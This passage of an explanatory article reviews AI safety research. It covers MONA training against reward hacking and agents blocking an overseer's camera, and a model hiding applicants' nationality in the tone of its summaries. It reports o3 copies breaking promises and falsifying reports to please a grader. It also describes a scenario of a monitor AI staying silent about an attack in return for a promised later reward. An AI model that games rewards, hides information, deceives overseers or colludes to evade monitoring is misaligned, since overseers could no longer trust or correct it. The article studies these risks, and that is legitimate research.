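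The researchers varied how many steps of reward the agent took into account, from 1 to 50. When the overseer's approval was accurate, an agent with a one-step horizon did the job as intended. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When the approval was inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well. The horizon could safely be longer when blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one.

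MONA could also remove the cheating after an agent had learned it. The researchers took a network that always blocked the camera and trained it further with MONA, and it learned to push in one box and stop. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* uses the published code and confirms the original contrast between MONA and ordinary training.

A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, even when the agent plans perfectly within it. Farquhar and colleagues describe a choice between two paths with total rewards of 91 and −91. These totals could come from rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the first path and −1, 10 and −100 on the second. An agent that counts only the first step, or all three, would then take the first path, but an agent that counts the first two would take the second.

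### What MONA costs

Another experiment measured how much reward MONA gives up. A model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. It received a reward of 1 if the decision matched the data and -1 if it did not. The researchers arranged the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. They penalised summaries that mentioned nationality.

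Without using nationality, the best average reward is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, and the MONA model roughly matched it. The model with ordinary training scored higher by hiding the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The designers were glad to lose this extra reward, but it would have been worth keeping if the reward had measured exactly what they wanted.

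Farquhar and colleagues suggest that MONA would probably have stopped AlphaGo from learning move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, a brilliant move that baffled experts at first. Filan considered this a poor example, because strong players seemed to see the point of the move soon after it was played. Some openings discovered by Go programs make sense to people only after about ten more moves, so an overseer would be more likely to reject those. Filan proposed training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. This would show how much performance is lost under MONA much better than loans or toy coding problems do.

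Shortening the horizon is not enough to exclude later rewards if the overseer's approval itself depends on the final result. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model being trained soon learned to hide nationality again. Filan worried about a similar failure with human overseers, who might correctly foresee that a plan will make money without noticing that it does so by cheating.

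### Does the model follow its grader?

These experiments show which behaviour each kind of training strengthens, but not what goals the models have. As Turner argued, a model can reliably earn reward without reward being its goal.

One way to investigate is to change what a model believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this in a joint project between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. Their method has four steps:

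1. Invent a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents set in that world.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare their choices.

The documents describe only what each party prefers, so the model can't simply imitate an AI it has read about. The conflict between the parties also matters, because if the documents described only the style of code the grader liked, the model might adopt that style because it assumed users liked it too.

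For a feature such as using double quotation marks in code, the researchers calculate:

gap = log-odds of the feature when the grader prefers it − log-odds when the grader prefers the opposite

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the method could tell them apart. It mostly could, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

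The researchers then tested four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On questions of coding style, later copies sided more with the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts between the other parties, so the later copies hadn't just become more responsive to the documents in general.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then complete a task that required it. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

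| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early copy and 68 in the late one. Before reading any documents, the late copy broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, so most of the effect came from the opposite belief, which made it keep its promise. The same pattern appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

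Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that rewarded cheating on coding tests. On one question of style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

This is good evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it thinks its grader wants. It is weaker evidence about horizons, because the researchers compared different amounts and kinds of training, and mostly used short tasks. The o3 results also come from a single training run, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

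The results don't show why the models follow the grader. A model whose final goal was the grader's approval would side with the grader in these tests, and so would one that sought approval only to gain influence later. To distinguish these motives, an experimenter could try to convince a model that its scores no longer affect whether anyone retrains or uses it, and see whether it still tries to please the grader.

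### Rewards promised for much later

Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* that how far ahead a model plans when it wants only reward depends on exactly which reward it wants. Training usually delivers reward soon after the work, but this doesn't always make the model short-sighted. One model might want the reward for an episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. If it regards its entire period of use as one episode, it could make very long plans. Another model might care only about the credit for its current action. The two behave identically when training gives a single reward at the end. MONA can reward actions separately, which favours the second kind of model, although it may also produce a model with a mixture of other drives.

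Neither target specifies when the reward has to arrive. Mallen imagines an AI that monitors another AI and notices it attacking its developers' systems. The attacker could promise that, once in control, it would reward the monitor for staying silent. It could do this by finding the record of the monitor's decision and training on it with a high reward, perhaps years later.

Mallen gives reasons to take this seriously. Once in control, the attacking AI could reward the monitor while giving up almost nothing, and the monitor might expect this without an explicit promise. But the monitor may be too short-sighted to care. Developers could also delete its records to prevent anyone from rewarding its decision later, though the attacker might find a way to do so that takes more resources. The attacker would also no longer need to reward the monitor once it had control. But Mallen points out that,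 in a related case, the reward would require so little that even slight goodwill might be enough.

The monitor's choice depends on how much it discounts later rewards. Suppose reporting the attack earns 1 now, and staying silent earns nothing now but 100 in five years if the attacker succeeds and pays. A monitor that doesn't discount would stay silent if it estimated the chance of payment at more than 1 per cent. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.18 now, so the monitor would report the attack even if payment were certain. The two monitors could have behaved alike in training if every reward there arrived within a few days.

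Mallen considers it unclear how much to worry about this, and the argument remains a conjecture about motives. Training may instead produce nearer aims, because a model with a distant goal has to keep reasoning that a high score will serve that goal. If this reasoning never changes the model's behaviour in training, it may fade and leave a model that aims only for the score.

One proposed test is to offer a model full control of its own reward inside an isolated system, and truthfully tell it that the offer is real. A model that wants reward now should accept, even if developers then decide not to use the model, while one that wants influence later should refuse. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and developers could easily spoil it by training against models that accept. Such training might teach a model to distrust the offer, or it might favour models with more distant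 aims, which would lengthen the horizon of a model's motives even if its training tasks stayed the same length.
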